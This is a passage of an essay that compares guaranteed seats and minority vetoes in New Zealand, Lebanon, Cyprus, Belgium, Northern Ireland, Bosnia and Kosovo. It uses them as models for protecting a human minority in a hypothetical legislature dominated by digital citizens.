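In October 2025, 42 councils held votes, open to all local voters, on whether to keep their Māori wards. Eighteen councils kept the wards and 24 lost them, although the national total was about 542,000 votes to keep them and 468,000 to remove them. Porirua kept its wards with 67% of the vote, while Ōtorohanga lost its wards by 121 votes.

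The polls show how insecure a guarantee is when the majority can vote on it, but also that many non-Māori supported the wards. Māori are less than a fifth of New Zealand's population, and half of those who took part voted to keep the wards, so most of those votes almost certainly came from non-Māori.

### The 2026 election

New Zealand First announced in February 2026 that it would campaign for a binding referendum on the Māori electorates. After the November election, ACT said it might ask for one too, possibly in November 2027. The Spinoff points out that most voters in such a referendum would not be Māori, so it could abolish the seats even if Māori voted strongly to keep them.

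In the final count of the 2026 election, the governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and Opportunity, a centrist party new to Parliament, won seven (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026). Reuters reported that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, would need Opportunity's support to stay in office (*New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026).

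In early December, the parties were still negotiating and had not agreed on coalition terms. *What Māori policy will be on the table in coalition negotiations?* (Rātana, 2026) sets out their positions. Luxon has said the Māori seats don't make much sense. A referendum on them is not a priority for National, but he has not ruled one out. Opportunity opposes abolishing the seats, but it is unclear whether the party would accept a referendum. Some tribal leaders wanted New Zealand First to negotiate with Labour again, as it had in 2017, although the two parties had ruled each other out.

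The three governing parties are one vote short of being able to abolish the Māori electorates by themselves, partly because of the electorates themselves. Without Te Pāti Māori's four extra seats, Parliament would have 126 members, and the three parties' 65 seats would be a majority. If National had not won its six extra seats either, the three parties would have only 59 of 120. So the electorates can make their own abolition harder when Parliament is closely divided, though this also gives their opponents another reason to want them gone.

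### Which of these supports would humans have?

Much of the support for the Māori electorates comes from the size of the Māori population, an advantage humans would not have. All Māori voters have a party vote, and about half also vote in general electorates, so parties that offend them can lose seats outside the Māori electorates. The Māori population is also growing. About a third of New Zealanders under 25 are Māori, according to The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament*, and there could be up to 20 Māori seats by 2048.

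The 1993 rule helped Māori because it linked their seats to their numbers at a time when they had too few seats for their population. In the thousand-to-one country, the same rule would leave humans with no seats at all. Humans would need a fixed share instead. The majority would find that harder to accept, because a fixed share would depart further from equality as the digital population grew.

Humans could negotiate something like the Treaty of Waitangi before giving digital minds the vote. But Māori were the majority when their chiefs signed the Treaty, and they still waited 27 years for seats and another 126 for a law that let the number of seats grow. The Treaty became more useful once later generations, including many non-Māori, thought their government should honour it. An agreement with digital minds would similarly depend on whether those created long afterwards felt bound by it.

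Protest would also depend on the majority's sympathy. Human protesters might persuade digital voters that abolishing the guarantee would be unfair, as Māori seem to have persuaded many other New Zealanders. The protesters would have much less power to disrupt the economy if it no longer needed human workers.

Coalition bargaining is the most promising support for guaranteed human seats, because it depends on seats rather than population. If the digital members were evenly split between two parties, neither party could repeal the guarantee without the other, and each might prefer to keep the humans as a possible partner. This is roughly how the Māori Party protected the seats in 2008. But a united digital majority would not need a partner and could repeal an unentrenched guarantee in a single vote.

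## What happened in Lebanon when seat shares were fixed and populations changed?

Lebanon has given its religious communities fixed shares of parliament since 1943. Christians were about half of the country's residents then and are roughly a third of its citizens now, but they have never held less than half of the seats. Politicians have renegotiated the ratio once, after a civil war, and have never abolished it. Lebanon is therefore the closest real case to the fixed share that humans would need.

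### Reserved seats that everyone votes for

Lebanon's parliament has 128 seats, 64 for Christians and 64 for Muslims, a category that includes Druze and Alawites. The electoral law divides each half among smaller communities. Maronite Catholics have 34 seats, for example, and Sunni and Shia Muslims have 27 each. The law also assigns every seat to a district. Aley, in the hills above Beirut, has two Maronite seats, two Druze and one Greek Orthodox.

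Everyone registered in Aley can vote for candidates of any of these communities, so Druze voters help choose the Maronite members. But only a Maronite can win a Maronite seat. India's reserved seats work the same way, while New Zealand's Māori electorates restrict who can vote instead of who can run.

Until 2018, voters could choose as many candidates as there were seats, and the Maronite candidates with the most votes took the Maronite seats. Voters now pick one party list and can mark one candidate on it. Lists win seats in proportion to their votes. Officials then rank all the candidates by their share of the marked votes and work down the ranking, skipping anyone whose list or community has already filled its seats. A popular candidate can therefore lose to a much less popular one from another community.

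The US Department of State notes in its report on religious freedom in 2023 that Lebanese citizens who list no religion on their official registration cannot hold a seat designated for a religious community. Since every seat is designated for one, these citizens cannot sit in parliament. A legislature that divided all its seats between humans and digital minds would likewise exclude anyone whom the law placed in neither group.

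### From a census to a ratio of six to five

The ratio of Christian to Muslim seats began with an argument about counting emigrants. France took control of Lebanon after the First World War and enlarged the mostly Christian district of Mount Lebanon with mostly Muslim regions. *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin, 2009) shows that people who had left for the Americas then became important because the great majority of them were Christian. In the 1921 census, Christians made up only 50.8% of residents. Officials added the emigrants who still paid taxes, which raised the Christian share to 53.4%.

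In Lebanon's last census, in 1932, Christians were 50.8% of residents but 59.2% of a total that included all emigrants, according to the table in The Monthly's *Evolution of the Lebanese Electorate 2009-2015* (2025). A decree of June 1943 gave Christians 32 of 54 seats, or 59.3%, nearly the same as their share with emigrants included. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election, and the two sides settled on 30 Christian and 25 Muslim seats. This 6-to-5 ratio gave Christians 54.5% of the seats, about halfway between their two census shares.

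Under the National Pact, an unwritten agreement made later that year, the president would be a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker a Shia. For the next three decades the number of seats was always divisible by eleven. It reached 99 in 1960, with 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims.

So the 6 to 5 ratio was a political bargain from the start, though its defenders could point to a census. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* quotes a 1999 paper in which the scholar Rania Maktabi questioned that evidence, arguing that Muslims had been the majority ever since France created the state.

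### How much did the ratio contribute to the civil war?

The Muslim population grew faster than the Christian one after 1943, and by the 1970s few people believed that Christians were still the majority. When war broke out in 1975, an alliance of left-wing and mostly Muslim parties under the Druze politician Kamal Jumblatt demanded an end to allocating seats by religion. The fixed ratio of Christian to Muslim seats was a real grievance, but it was hard to change peacefully because any change needed votes from the Christian majority in parliament, which existed because of the ratio.

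A concession on the ratio did not stop the war. In February 1976, ten months after the fighting began, the Maronite president, Suleiman Frangieh, announced a Syrian-backed plan to divide the seats equally between Christians and Muslims. Jumblatt thought the plan did not go nearly far enough, and the war continued until 1990. The settlement that ended it included the same equal split.

Other causes of the civil war were probably more important than the fixed seat shares. A 1969 agreement had let Palestinian armed groups operate from Lebanon, and many more fighters arrived after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. Christian parties built up militias to oppose them. Syria sent troops in 1976, and Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982. The largely Shia south was also much poorer than Beirut. The political scientist Farid el-Khazen gives most weight to the Palestinian armed presence and the regional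 conflict behind it in *The Breakdown of the State in Lebanon* (2000). Late in the war, some of the worst fighting was between rival Christian forces and between rival Shia ones, which a dispute over the Christian share of seats cannot explain.

### The equal split

In 1989, surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, to negotiate a settlement. UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024) enlarges parliament to 108 seats and divides them equally between Christians and Muslims. Each half is then divided among its religious communities in proportion to their size. Christians already had 54 of the 99 seats, so the negotiators could reach equality by adding nine Muslim seats and removing no Christian ones. The Maronites lost more from another part of the agreement, which moved much of the president's power to the cabinet.

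Parliament raised the total again in 1992, to 128. Peace Accords Matrix's *Electoral/Political Party Reform* describes the larger legislature as the only electoral reform that was carried out. Many Christians boycotted that year's election because Syrian troops were still in the country, but the Christian seats were still filled. One candidate won a seat in Byblos with 41 votes. Jaulin cites the political scientist Elizabeth Picard's finding that Muslim voters elected most of the Christian members under the district boundaries of 1992 and 1996, so holding half of the seats did not give Christians the power to block laws.

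The old six-to-five ratio was supposed to reflect a census, so a new census could have discredited it. Supporters of the equal split defend it instead as a partnership between Christians and Muslims. Rafic Hariri, the prime minister for much of the 1990s, is widely credited with saying that Lebanon had stopped counting. Rabih Haber, who runs the polling firm Statistics Lebanon, told The Nation that Muslims would keep a majority if seats followed the true numbers, and that "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". A guarantee for humans would be safer if it were also defended as a partnership, because no population figure could refute that justification.

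The negotiators at Taif meant the equal split to last only until parliament passed an election law without religious quotas. They called the abolition of political sectarianism a fundamental national objective. The French high commissioner Henry de Jouvenel had also called power-sharing between the communities transitional when the first constitution adopted it in 1926, and it is still in place a hundred years later.

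### Why there has been no census since 1932

Country Studies, a series published by the US Library of Congress, reports that the government avoided a new census because Christians feared that evidence of a Muslim majority would cost them their privileges. An official at the state statistics agency told L'Orient Today that the agency was not allowed to count people by religion. The equal split of seats no longer depends on a census, but the division within each half does, so new figures could also start disputes between Sunnis and Shias.

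Unofficial estimates vary. The State Department cites Statistics Lebanon's figures of 69.3% Muslim and 30.5% Christian among citizens, while The Monthly puts the shares at 64% and 36%. When the prime minister Najib Mikati presented an estimate of 19.4% for Christians, the historian Alexandre Abi Younes replied that the figure was around 35%. A range of 30% to 36% seems most reasonable, and proportional allocation would then give Christians 39 to 46 of the 128 seats.

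| Period | Christian share of population | Christian share of seats | Representation per Christian, compared with a Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 (residents in the 1932 census) | 50.8% | 54.5% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 1990s (Picard's figure) | 40% | 50% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2023 (Statistics Lebanon) | 30.5% | 50% | 2.3 to 1 |

The population figures are rough, but the trend is clear. If the old ratio had still applied in the 1990s, each Christian would have had 1.8 times as much representation as each Muslim. The Taif Agreement reduced that to 1.5, but population growth has since raised it above 1.8. The gap is now about as large as that between New Caledonia's most and least represented provinces.

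With seat shares fixed and no census to settle the argument, politicians have fought over who can become a citizen. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* reports that a 1994 decree naturalised about 153,000 people, or 202,527 with later marriages and births, and that 78.5% of them were Muslim. Christian parties and churches then campaigned for a law to restore nationality to emigrants' descendants, most of whom are Christian. Parliament passed it in 2015, and estimates suggested that 250,000 to 300,000 people might apply. By the time the law expired in November 2025, published decrees had restored nationality to only 943 people.

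Vagueness about population numbers has helped to protect Lebanon's ratio of Christian to Muslim seats. Maktabi thinks the fear of a census is overblown, since everybody already knows that Muslims are the majority. But people can still argue about whether Christians are 30% or 36% of the population. If there were a thousand digital citizens for every human, nobody could be vague about the numbers in the same way.

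### Has power-sharing paralysed the country?

Lebanon had no president from May 2014 to October 2016 and again from October 2022 to January 2025, because parliament could not agree on one. Scholars disagree about whether power-sharing is to blame for these deadlocks.

The Dutch-American political scientist Arend Lijphart is the best-known defender of what he called consociational democracy, in which the leaders of all the main communities govern together and divide public posts in proportion to population. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he judged that the system had worked satisfactorily in Lebanon for some thirty years, during which no community dominated the others. He thought its main weakness was rigidity, including a seat ratio that could not change with the population. He later argued that groups should be free to define themselves through elections, for example by forming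 parties under proportional representation, instead of having the law fix their identities and shares.

Michael Hudson, an American specialist on Lebanon, disagreed with this favourable account in a 1976 article on the limits of consociational democracy. He argued that a bargain among a few communal leaders had left the state too weak to cope with rapid social change. In *The Politics of Sectarianism in Postwar Lebanon* (2015), Bassel Salloukh and colleagues argue that leaders since Taif have used their communities' share of posts to hand out jobs and services, which keeps voters dependent on them and makes it hard for parties without a religious base to grow.

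Fixed seats do not appear to cause the deadlocks. Parliament passes ordinary laws by a simple majority, so a community with half of the seats has no formal veto. The presidency has fallen vacant because two-thirds of members must be present to elect a president, and a large minority can block the vote by staying away. Deadlocks also became much worse after Syrian troops left in 2005, although the ratio of seats stayed the same. Until then, Syria had settled many disputes itself. It is harder to tell whether power-sharing prevented domination, because Syria dominated all the communities for fifteen years and Hezbollah, a Shia party with its own army, has had military power out of proportion to its seats.

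Reserving a fixed share of seats for humans is therefore unlikely to paralyse a digital-majority legislature that decides by simple majority. Vetoes are more likely to cause deadlock, in Lebanon and other divided societies.

### The Senate that does not exist

Article 22 of Lebanon's constitution provides for a Senate that resembles a chamber reserved for humans. Once voters have elected the first parliament without religious quotas, the Senate is to represent all the religious communities, with powers over major national issues only. The lower house would then represent citizens as individuals. Lebanon had a small Senate under its 1926 constitution, but an amendment abolished it the following year.

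The new Senate has never met because it was to be created only once parliament was elected without religious quotas, and every election since Taif has used them. This order of events also discourages Christians from accepting the change, since they would give up their guaranteed half of the seats in the house that makes the laws before the Senate existed. The Taif text gives the Senate powers over "crucial issues" but does not specify how many senators each community would have, who would choose them or whether they could veto a law.

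If a digital majority offered humans their own chamber in exchange for their reserved seats, humans would be wise to insist that the chamber be operating, with its powers written down, before they gave up any seats.

### The blocking third

The Taif Agreement created a veto within the cabinet. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a list of major issues, including war, the budget, the election law and the citizenship law, requires the approval of two-thirds of the ministers. A cabinet also falls if more than a third of its ministers resign.

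These rules made the number of ministers on each side very important. An eighteen-month dispute over giving the opposition a larger share of the cabinet ended in May 2008, after Hezbollah and its allies had seized much of west Beirut. Party leaders met in Doha, Qatar, and gave the opposition 11 of 30 ministers. A two-thirds majority required 20 votes, so 11 ministers were just enough to block a decision. Dakiki (2008), in *At last, Lebanese factions reach agreement*, reported that this "blocking minority" could veto any government decision. Strictly, it could veto only decisions on the list, but the opposition could influence the rest by threatening a mass resignation.

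The opposition carried out that threat in January 2011. By then it had only ten ministers of its own, one too few to bring down the government. An eleventh minister, from the president's share, resigned with them, and the government fell.

Both sides at Doha were coalitions that included more than one religious community. The opposition joined the main Shia parties to a large Christian one, the Free Patriotic Movement. It got its blocking third in a bargain between the coalitions after a show of armed force, and later governments had to renegotiate it. If humans wanted the same power, they would need a constitution that guaranteed them more than a third of the ministers in every cabinet. Otherwise, if they brought down one government, the digital parties could form the next without them.

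### The postponed election of 2026

Lebanon was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. On March 9, a week after Hezbollah entered the US-Israeli war with Iran, members voted 76 to 41 to extend their own term by two years. *An Extension Under Fire* (Kayssi, 2026) reports that nobody at the session thought a May election was realistic, since Israeli strikes had displaced about 800,000 people. The main Christian parties accepted a delay but wanted a much shorter one. Members suggested two, four or six months, and some of the Christian parties' leaders were willing to accept a year. The speaker, Nabih Berri, put only the two-year extension to a vote.

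Reserving half of the seats for Christians did not help the Christian parties that wanted a shorter delay. Parliament has only 64 Muslim members, so at least 12 of the 76 votes for the delay must have come from Christians. Control over the agenda also mattered, because the Christian parties never got a vote on a shorter delay. No Lebanese community can veto a bill to prolong parliament, as the House of Lords can in Britain.

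The Constitutional Council unanimously rejected challenges to the extension on April 7, according to International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026), so parliament's term now runs until May 2028. Kayssi points out that such extensions are common. The parliament elected in 1972 sat throughout the civil war, and the one elected in 2009 sat until 2018.

Members have reopened the electoral law. Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) counted ten proposals in October, on subjects including electoral districts and votes for expatriates. How much emigrants should count, a question that shaped the ratio in 1921, is therefore still unsettled. Tayyar's *الانتخابات... تمديد جديد في الأفق؟*, on the Free Patriotic Movement's website, says the Senate is also under discussion and quotes political sources who fear that a long argument over the law will become an excuse for another delay. There was already talk of extending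 parliament's term to 2030, although Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or agreement to do so.

### How much faster would the gap grow with digital minds?

Lebanon's ratio became harder to defend as the populations moved apart, but this took generations. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) gives estimates that the Christian population had grown by 174.5% since 1932 and the Muslim population by 785.1%. The number of Muslims per Christian therefore rose by a factor of

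8.851 / 2.745 ≈ 3.2

in 87 years, which means that it doubled about every 51 years.

If each digital mind were copied once a year, the number of digital citizens per human would double every year. A population shift that took 87 years in Lebanon would take about 20 months. If humans and digital minds began with equal numbers and half the seats each, within 15 months humans would be more over-represented than Lebanon's Christians are today. Copying would produce a thousand-to-one ratio in ten years, which would take more than 500 years at Lebanon's pace.

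Lebanon's National Pact and the Taif Agreement were 46 years apart. On the figures in the table above, digital minds would produce a population shift as large as Lebanon's between 1943 and the 1990s in about eight months. They might demand a new settlement every year, and humans would have less to bargain with each time. When Lebanon's Christians accepted the equal split, they were still about 40% of the population and had militias and foreign allies.

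Repeated small concessions could also weaken a guarantee without abolishing it. At Taif, Christians gave up a twelfth of their share of seats, which fell from 54.5% to 50%. If humans began with half of the seats and gave up a twelfth of their share every year, they would still have about 21% after ten years, when they were 0.1% of the population. But if laws needed a two-thirds majority to pass, humans would have lost the power to block them in the fifth year.

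## Do vetoes and concurrent majorities protect a group better than seats?

A veto can stop a united majority, which a minority of seats cannot do, but it works only while the majority obeys the constitution. Cyprus, Belgium, Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Kosovo have given outnumbered groups a veto or a power of delay. The groups have sometimes used these powers to protect themselves and sometimes to win unrelated arguments, and governments have found several ways around them.

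### Calhoun's argument and Madison's worry

The best-known argument for giving a minority a veto comes from John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former US vice president who was defending slavery. He set it out in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, a year after his death. He argued that elections do not protect a minority, because whoever wins a majority can tax and spend at everyone else's expense. Popular rule, in his view, was really "government of a part over a part" (quoted in Rice, 1991, *John C. Calhoun*). He thought a written constitution, a separation of powers and a free press would help but could not hold back a determined majority. His remedy was the concurrent majority, under which each major interest affected by a law would vote on it separately, and the law would pass only if all of them approved.

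One objection to vetoes is that they could cause deadlock. Calhoun replied that groups would compromise because having no government would be worse, and he pointed out that twelve jurors usually agree. But jurors have no personal stake in the verdict, while groups in a legislature have a stake in its decisions and may not be under equal pressure to compromise. If a stalled budget stopped the basic income but left the data centres running, humans would have to give in first.

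Calhoun wanted this veto for the slaveholding South. More than half the people of South Carolina were enslaved in 1850 and would have had no vote in any of his groups. *Calhoun versus Madison* recounts that his argument still convinced the English liberal Lord Acton that the Confederacy was defending minority rights. A human veto could do similar harm if humans owned digital minds, because the owners could block a law freeing those minds.

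James Madison worried about minority vetoes long before Calhoun wrote. In *The Federalist 58* (1788), he considered requiring more than a majority to pass laws. He accepted that this might protect some interests but thought it would transfer power to the minority, which could excuse itself from fair sacrifices or demand unreasonable favours in an emergency. He preferred a large republic with so many competing interests that a majority would rarely unite to oppress anyone. That remedy would protect humans only on subjects that divided the digital citizens.

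### Four forms of veto

Constitutions have given groups vetoes, or something close to them, in four main ways:

- A separate majority, where a law needs a majority of each group's members as well as of the whole house.
- A complaint that suspends a bill while someone reviews it.
- A court ruling on whether a bill really damages a group's vital interests.
- A second chamber whose consent every law needs.

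Many countries combine guaranteed seats with vetoes or concurrent majorities. In Bosnia, for example, a complaint in the second chamber triggers a requirement for a separate majority, and a court may have to decide whether the complaint is valid.

### Cyprus, 1960 to 1963

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Turkish Cypriots received extra seats and vetoes. Greek Cypriots elected 35 members of the House of Representatives and Turkish Cypriots elected 15, although a proportional split would have been 40 to 10, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*. Most laws needed a simple majority, but taxes, changes to the electoral law and laws on separate municipalities in the five main towns needed a majority of the voting members from each community. Eight Turkish Cypriot members could therefore defeat a tax that the other 42 members supported.

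In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members refused to renew the tax laws left over from British rule, mainly because they thought the government was too slow to keep promises unrelated to tax, including one to give Turkish Cypriots 30% of civil service jobs. The veto was a strong bargaining tool because the old tax laws had an expiry date. If those laws had stayed in force until both groups agreed on new ones, nobody could have threatened to leave the state without revenue.

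The dispute over municipalities showed how a government could get round the veto. When the two communities could not agree on a law, the government issued a decree replacing the municipalities, and the Turkish Cypriots' own communal chamber passed a law to keep theirs. In April 1963 the constitutional court, which had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral German president, ruled against both sides. The country's president, Archbishop Makarios, would not accept the ruling, and the court's president soon resigned.

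That November, Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional amendments, one of which would have abolished the separate majorities. The proposal called them "obviously contrary to all democratic principles", according to the text in *point 5 of november 30 1963 proposal* on the blog antifon (2011). Turkey rejected the amendments, and fighting between the communities began in December. The Turkish Cypriot members stopped attending, and the two sides still dispute whether the members walked out or were kept out.

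The Turkish Cypriots' seats in the House have been empty since 1963, according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*, but the House has continued to pass laws. Article 62 of the constitution allowed the number of seats to change only with the support of two-thirds of each community's members. Yet in 1985 the House enlarged itself from 50 seats to 80, reserving 24 for the absent Turkish Cypriots. It has also amended other parts of the constitution without them, and the text of one amendment on Legislationline cites the "law of necessity" as justification.

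The vetoes probably did not cause the breakdown by themselves. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, and both communities had armed groups. The Cyprus House of Representatives' *Historical review* blames "divisive elements" in the constitution, including the separate majorities, while the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *The Constitution* blames Greek Cypriots for objecting to power-sharing after they had agreed to it.

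### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgium has had a milder system for more than fifty years. Its French speakers are about 40% of the population. Members of the national parliament belong to either a Dutch or a French language group, and laws on some basic matters, such as the powers of the regions, need a majority in each group and two-thirds of all votes.

On most other bills, a language group has only the "alarm bell". If three-quarters of its members sign a motion stating that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends the bill for up to 30 days while the cabinet prepares an opinion. Parliament can then pass the bill, and the same group cannot suspend it this way again.

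Belgium's alarm bell procedure lets a language group suspend a bill for 30 days and send its complaint to the cabinet, which must have equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister. These ministers have to find a compromise or risk bringing down their own government. Language groups have used the alarm bell in the national parliament only twice, in 1985 and 2010. The second time, French speakers used it against a bill to split the electoral district around Brussels, and the parties eventually split it by agreement in 2012. Humans would get much less from the same procedure without guaranteed ministers, since an entirely digital cabinet could wait out the 30 days.

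### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The Northern Ireland Assembly, which grew out of the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, lets a group veto almost anything. Its members register as unionist (for staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (for a united Ireland) or other. Most votes need a simple majority, but if 30 members sign a petition of concern, the measure needs more support. It must win either a majority of unionists, of nationalists and of the whole Assembly, or 60% of the whole with at least 40% of unionists and 40% of nationalists.

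The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* found that members of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) signed 86 of the 115 petitions in the 2011 to 2016 Assembly, and that 82 of those had no signatures from other parties. The DUP held 38 of the 108 seats, enough to file a petition alone. The total overstates how widely the veto was used, because members filed a separate petition for each amendment. The 115 petitions covered 31 bills and motions, and the DUP aimed 47 of them at amendments to a single welfare bill.

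Many of these petitions had little to do with protecting a community. In November 2015 the DUP used one to block same-sex marriage after members had voted for it by 53 to 52. Petitions also blocked any punishment for three of the five members found guilty of misconduct since September 2012. But the legal scholar Alex Schwartz found that the Assembly still passed 86 laws between 2007 and 2014, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto.

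The UK Parliament could also override a deadlock. It passed the disputed welfare reforms after the parties reached a deal in 2015. In 2019, while the Assembly was not sitting, Parliament legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland.

The parties agreed in January 2020 to use petitions only as a last resort, and they filed none in the next two years, according to the UK Government's *Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2022). The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* then tightened the rules. The 30 signatures can no longer all come from one party, and 30 members must confirm the petition after 14 days. Petitions can no longer block punishments for misconduct or the first vote on a bill's general principles.

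Unionists used the veto again in January 2026 to block a motion seeking observer status for Northern Ireland in the European Parliament. This was the first successful petition since 2015, according to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) record that the motion won by 50 votes to 33 but failed because all 33 unionists voted against it. Only 32 members had confirmed the petition, so the petition would have failed if three had changed their minds. The motion had no legal effect, and the parties had agreed in 2020 not to veto such motions. In *Petition of concern confusion exposes Stormont farce* (2026), the SDLP complained that the Assembly still had not written that promise into its own rules.

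In June, three unionist parties blocked a plan to raise the minimum age of criminal responsibility (Emerson, *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority*, 2026). In October, the DUP threatened to use petitions against "elements of Sinn Fein business" because of a dispute over a parade (Love Ballymena, *DUP threatens to block Sinn Féin business at Stormont*, 2026). Within two weeks, the DUP filed a petition against a bill from Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, that required a plan for staffing Irish-language schools. The DUP's leader linked the petition to the parade, while the leader of another unionist party that signed it said the bill was expensive and unnecessary (Slugger O'Toole, *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26*, 2026). The bill fell on November 24, although 43 of the 73 members present supported it (Tuairisc.ie, *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i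 ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*).

Restricting one veto may also encourage politicians to use another. Any three of Northern Ireland's ministers can demand a cross-community vote within the government. *Briefing note on the NI Ministers Elections and PoC Bill* (2021), by the human rights group Committee on the Administration of Justice (CAJ), found that ministers had used this power as many times in the early part of the 2020 Assembly's term as in all of 2011 to 2016. CAJ suggested that this power might be replacing the petition of concern.

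### Bosnia's House of Peoples

The 1995 peace agreement gave Bosnia and Herzegovina's three main ethnic groups, the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, five seats each in the upper house, the House of Peoples. Every national law needs that house's consent. A Jewish or Roma citizen who belongs to none of the three groups cannot sit there, which the European Court of Human Rights ruled discriminatory in 2009.

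Three of a group's five delegates can declare that a bill threatens their people's vital interests. The bill then needs a majority of the voting delegates from each group. If most delegates from another group dispute the claim, a commission with one delegate from each group tries to settle it. If that fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court. Schwartz explained at a seminar reported in Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) that the group must show that the bill would damage its interests, not just that it objects.

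Delegates have rarely used this veto in the national parliament. They have had an easier one, because two-thirds of the members from either of the country's two regions can block a bill in either house without giving a reason. A 2009 study by Kasim Trnka and colleagues found that this regional veto defeated more than half of the bills that failed in the parliament's first decade. A group with both kinds of veto will probably use the one it doesn't have to justify.

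Delegates can also stop the House of Peoples from meeting by staying away, since it needs at least three from each group. Serb politicians boycotted national institutions in 2021 after the High Representative, an international official who supervises the peace agreement, imposed a ban on genocide denial. High Representatives have imposed many laws that the parliament would not pass. Their power has limited the damage from deadlock, but it has also let local politicians avoid unpopular compromises.

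The court is vulnerable too. Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb region, chooses two of the court's nine judges. After the last of them retired in January 2024, the region's assembly left both seats vacant. International judges hold another three seats, which helped the court keep working. A court that judged disputes between humans and digital minds would need a similar way to keep working if one side refused to appoint its judges.

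### Kosovo's double majority

Kosovo's 2008 constitution reserves 20 of the 120 seats in its Assembly for minorities, including ten for Serbs. A constitutional amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members (80) and two-thirds of those in the reserved seats (14). Seven minority members can therefore block an amendment that the other 113 support.

A separate rule covers a list of ordinary laws, including those on minority languages, education, local boundaries and cultural heritage. These need a majority of the minority members who vote as well as a majority of the whole. The constitution forbids referendums on anything on the list, so the government cannot use one to avoid this rule.

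Kosovo's government found a way around the double majority when it wanted an army. Serb members opposed the plan and could have blocked a constitutional amendment to create one. In December 2018 the Assembly instead passed ordinary laws that gave the existing security force a defence role, and the Serb members boycotted the vote. The double-majority rule stayed in the constitution, but the majority got most of what it wanted by treating the change as a new role for an existing force.

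### How the four designs compare

The table compares the four designs for the country with a thousand digital citizens per human. It assumes that 30 human members sit either in a shared house of 100 or in a human chamber, and that a law passes the human stage if a majority of all 30 support it. The first two rows follow from the rules. The other rows are judgments based on the history of such vetoes.

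| Test | A: fixed share of seats | B: human chamber, suspensive veto | C: human chamber, absolute veto | D: concurrent majorities on listed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power against a united digital majority | None under simple majority rule | Delay only | Can stop any law | Can stop laws on listed subjects |
| Human defectors needed to defeat it | None | 16 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Risk of deadlock | Low | Low | High | Moderate |
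| Temptation to use it for bargaining | Low, unless the digital parties are evenly divided | Moderate, and higher for urgent bills | High | Moderate, and higher if the list includes the budget |
| Ease of bypass | The majority has no need to bypass it | Easy, by waiting | Harder, by decree or emergency powers | The same ways, or by disguising the subject of a bill |

C formally gives humans the most power, but Northern Ireland's history suggests that they would also use it on subjects where they need no special protection. If a human chamber blocked a law on repairing data centres to get a better deal on pensions, digital citizens would have a good reason to want the chamber abolished, as several groups had with the House of Lords in 1909. D would protect the same basic interests with fewer chances for this kind of bargaining.

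A power to delay legislation might be stronger than it looks if digital members think faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a one-year delay would feel like a thousand years, and even Northern Ireland's 14-day wait would feel like 38 years. Digital members might make real concessions to avoid such a delay, but they would also have far more reason than Britain's MPs to resent it.

The counting rule matters as much as the number of defectors. In Cyprus the separate majorities counted only members who took part in the vote, so an absent member could not block a law. If a law instead needs the support of 16 of the 30 human members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. This protects humans if someone prevents their members from attending, but it also lets those members block a law by boycotting the vote. Bosnia's rule is riskier because a boycott there can stop every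 bill in the house.

None of the vetoes is much use if it applies only to bills. A digital government could cut the basic income by regulation, hand the decision to an independent agency or sign a treaty requiring the cut, so the human veto would have to cover those decisions too. Emergency decrees on protected subjects could expire after a few weeks unless the human members renewed them. In Cyprus, though, the majority eventually treated the other community's absence as the emergency, and a time limit would not have solved that.

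### Which subjects should the veto cover?

A short list of matters subject to veto might include human survival, property, citizenship and the guarantee itself. Each veto would need careful drafting, because a broad one could turn D into C.

A veto to protect human survival is the easiest to justify, but laws that threaten survival may not mention humans. A bill on electricity prices could make heating unaffordable, and a planning law could let data centres replace farmland. A veto limited to listed subjects, such as food, water and housing, would miss both. Listing effects instead would cover them but lead to more disputes, because almost any economic law affects what humans can afford. The constitution could combine the two lists by giving humans an automatic veto over the basic income and environmental standards, and a veto over other bills only if they could show a serious threat to their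 survival.

A veto over property would be the easiest to abuse. Nearly every tax takes someone's property, so the veto should probably cover only confiscation and taxes that fall more heavily on humans than on digital citizens with similar wealth. It should also exclude any claim to own a digital mind. Otherwise humans could use it to protect such ownership, as Calhoun wanted the South to use its veto to protect slavery.

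Humans would need to be able to veto any law that took away their citizenship. They would have a weaker case for blocking the admission of new digital citizens, since their share of seats and their veto would stay the same however many were admitted. The guarantee would have to cover the election rules for the human seats and the legal definition of a human, because changing either could give those seats to someone else.

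Bosnia's two regional constitutions list vital interests that a group can protect with a veto, such as language, education and religion, but they also let two-thirds of a group's delegates add any other issue. If human members had the same power, 20 of the 30 could claim a veto over anything.

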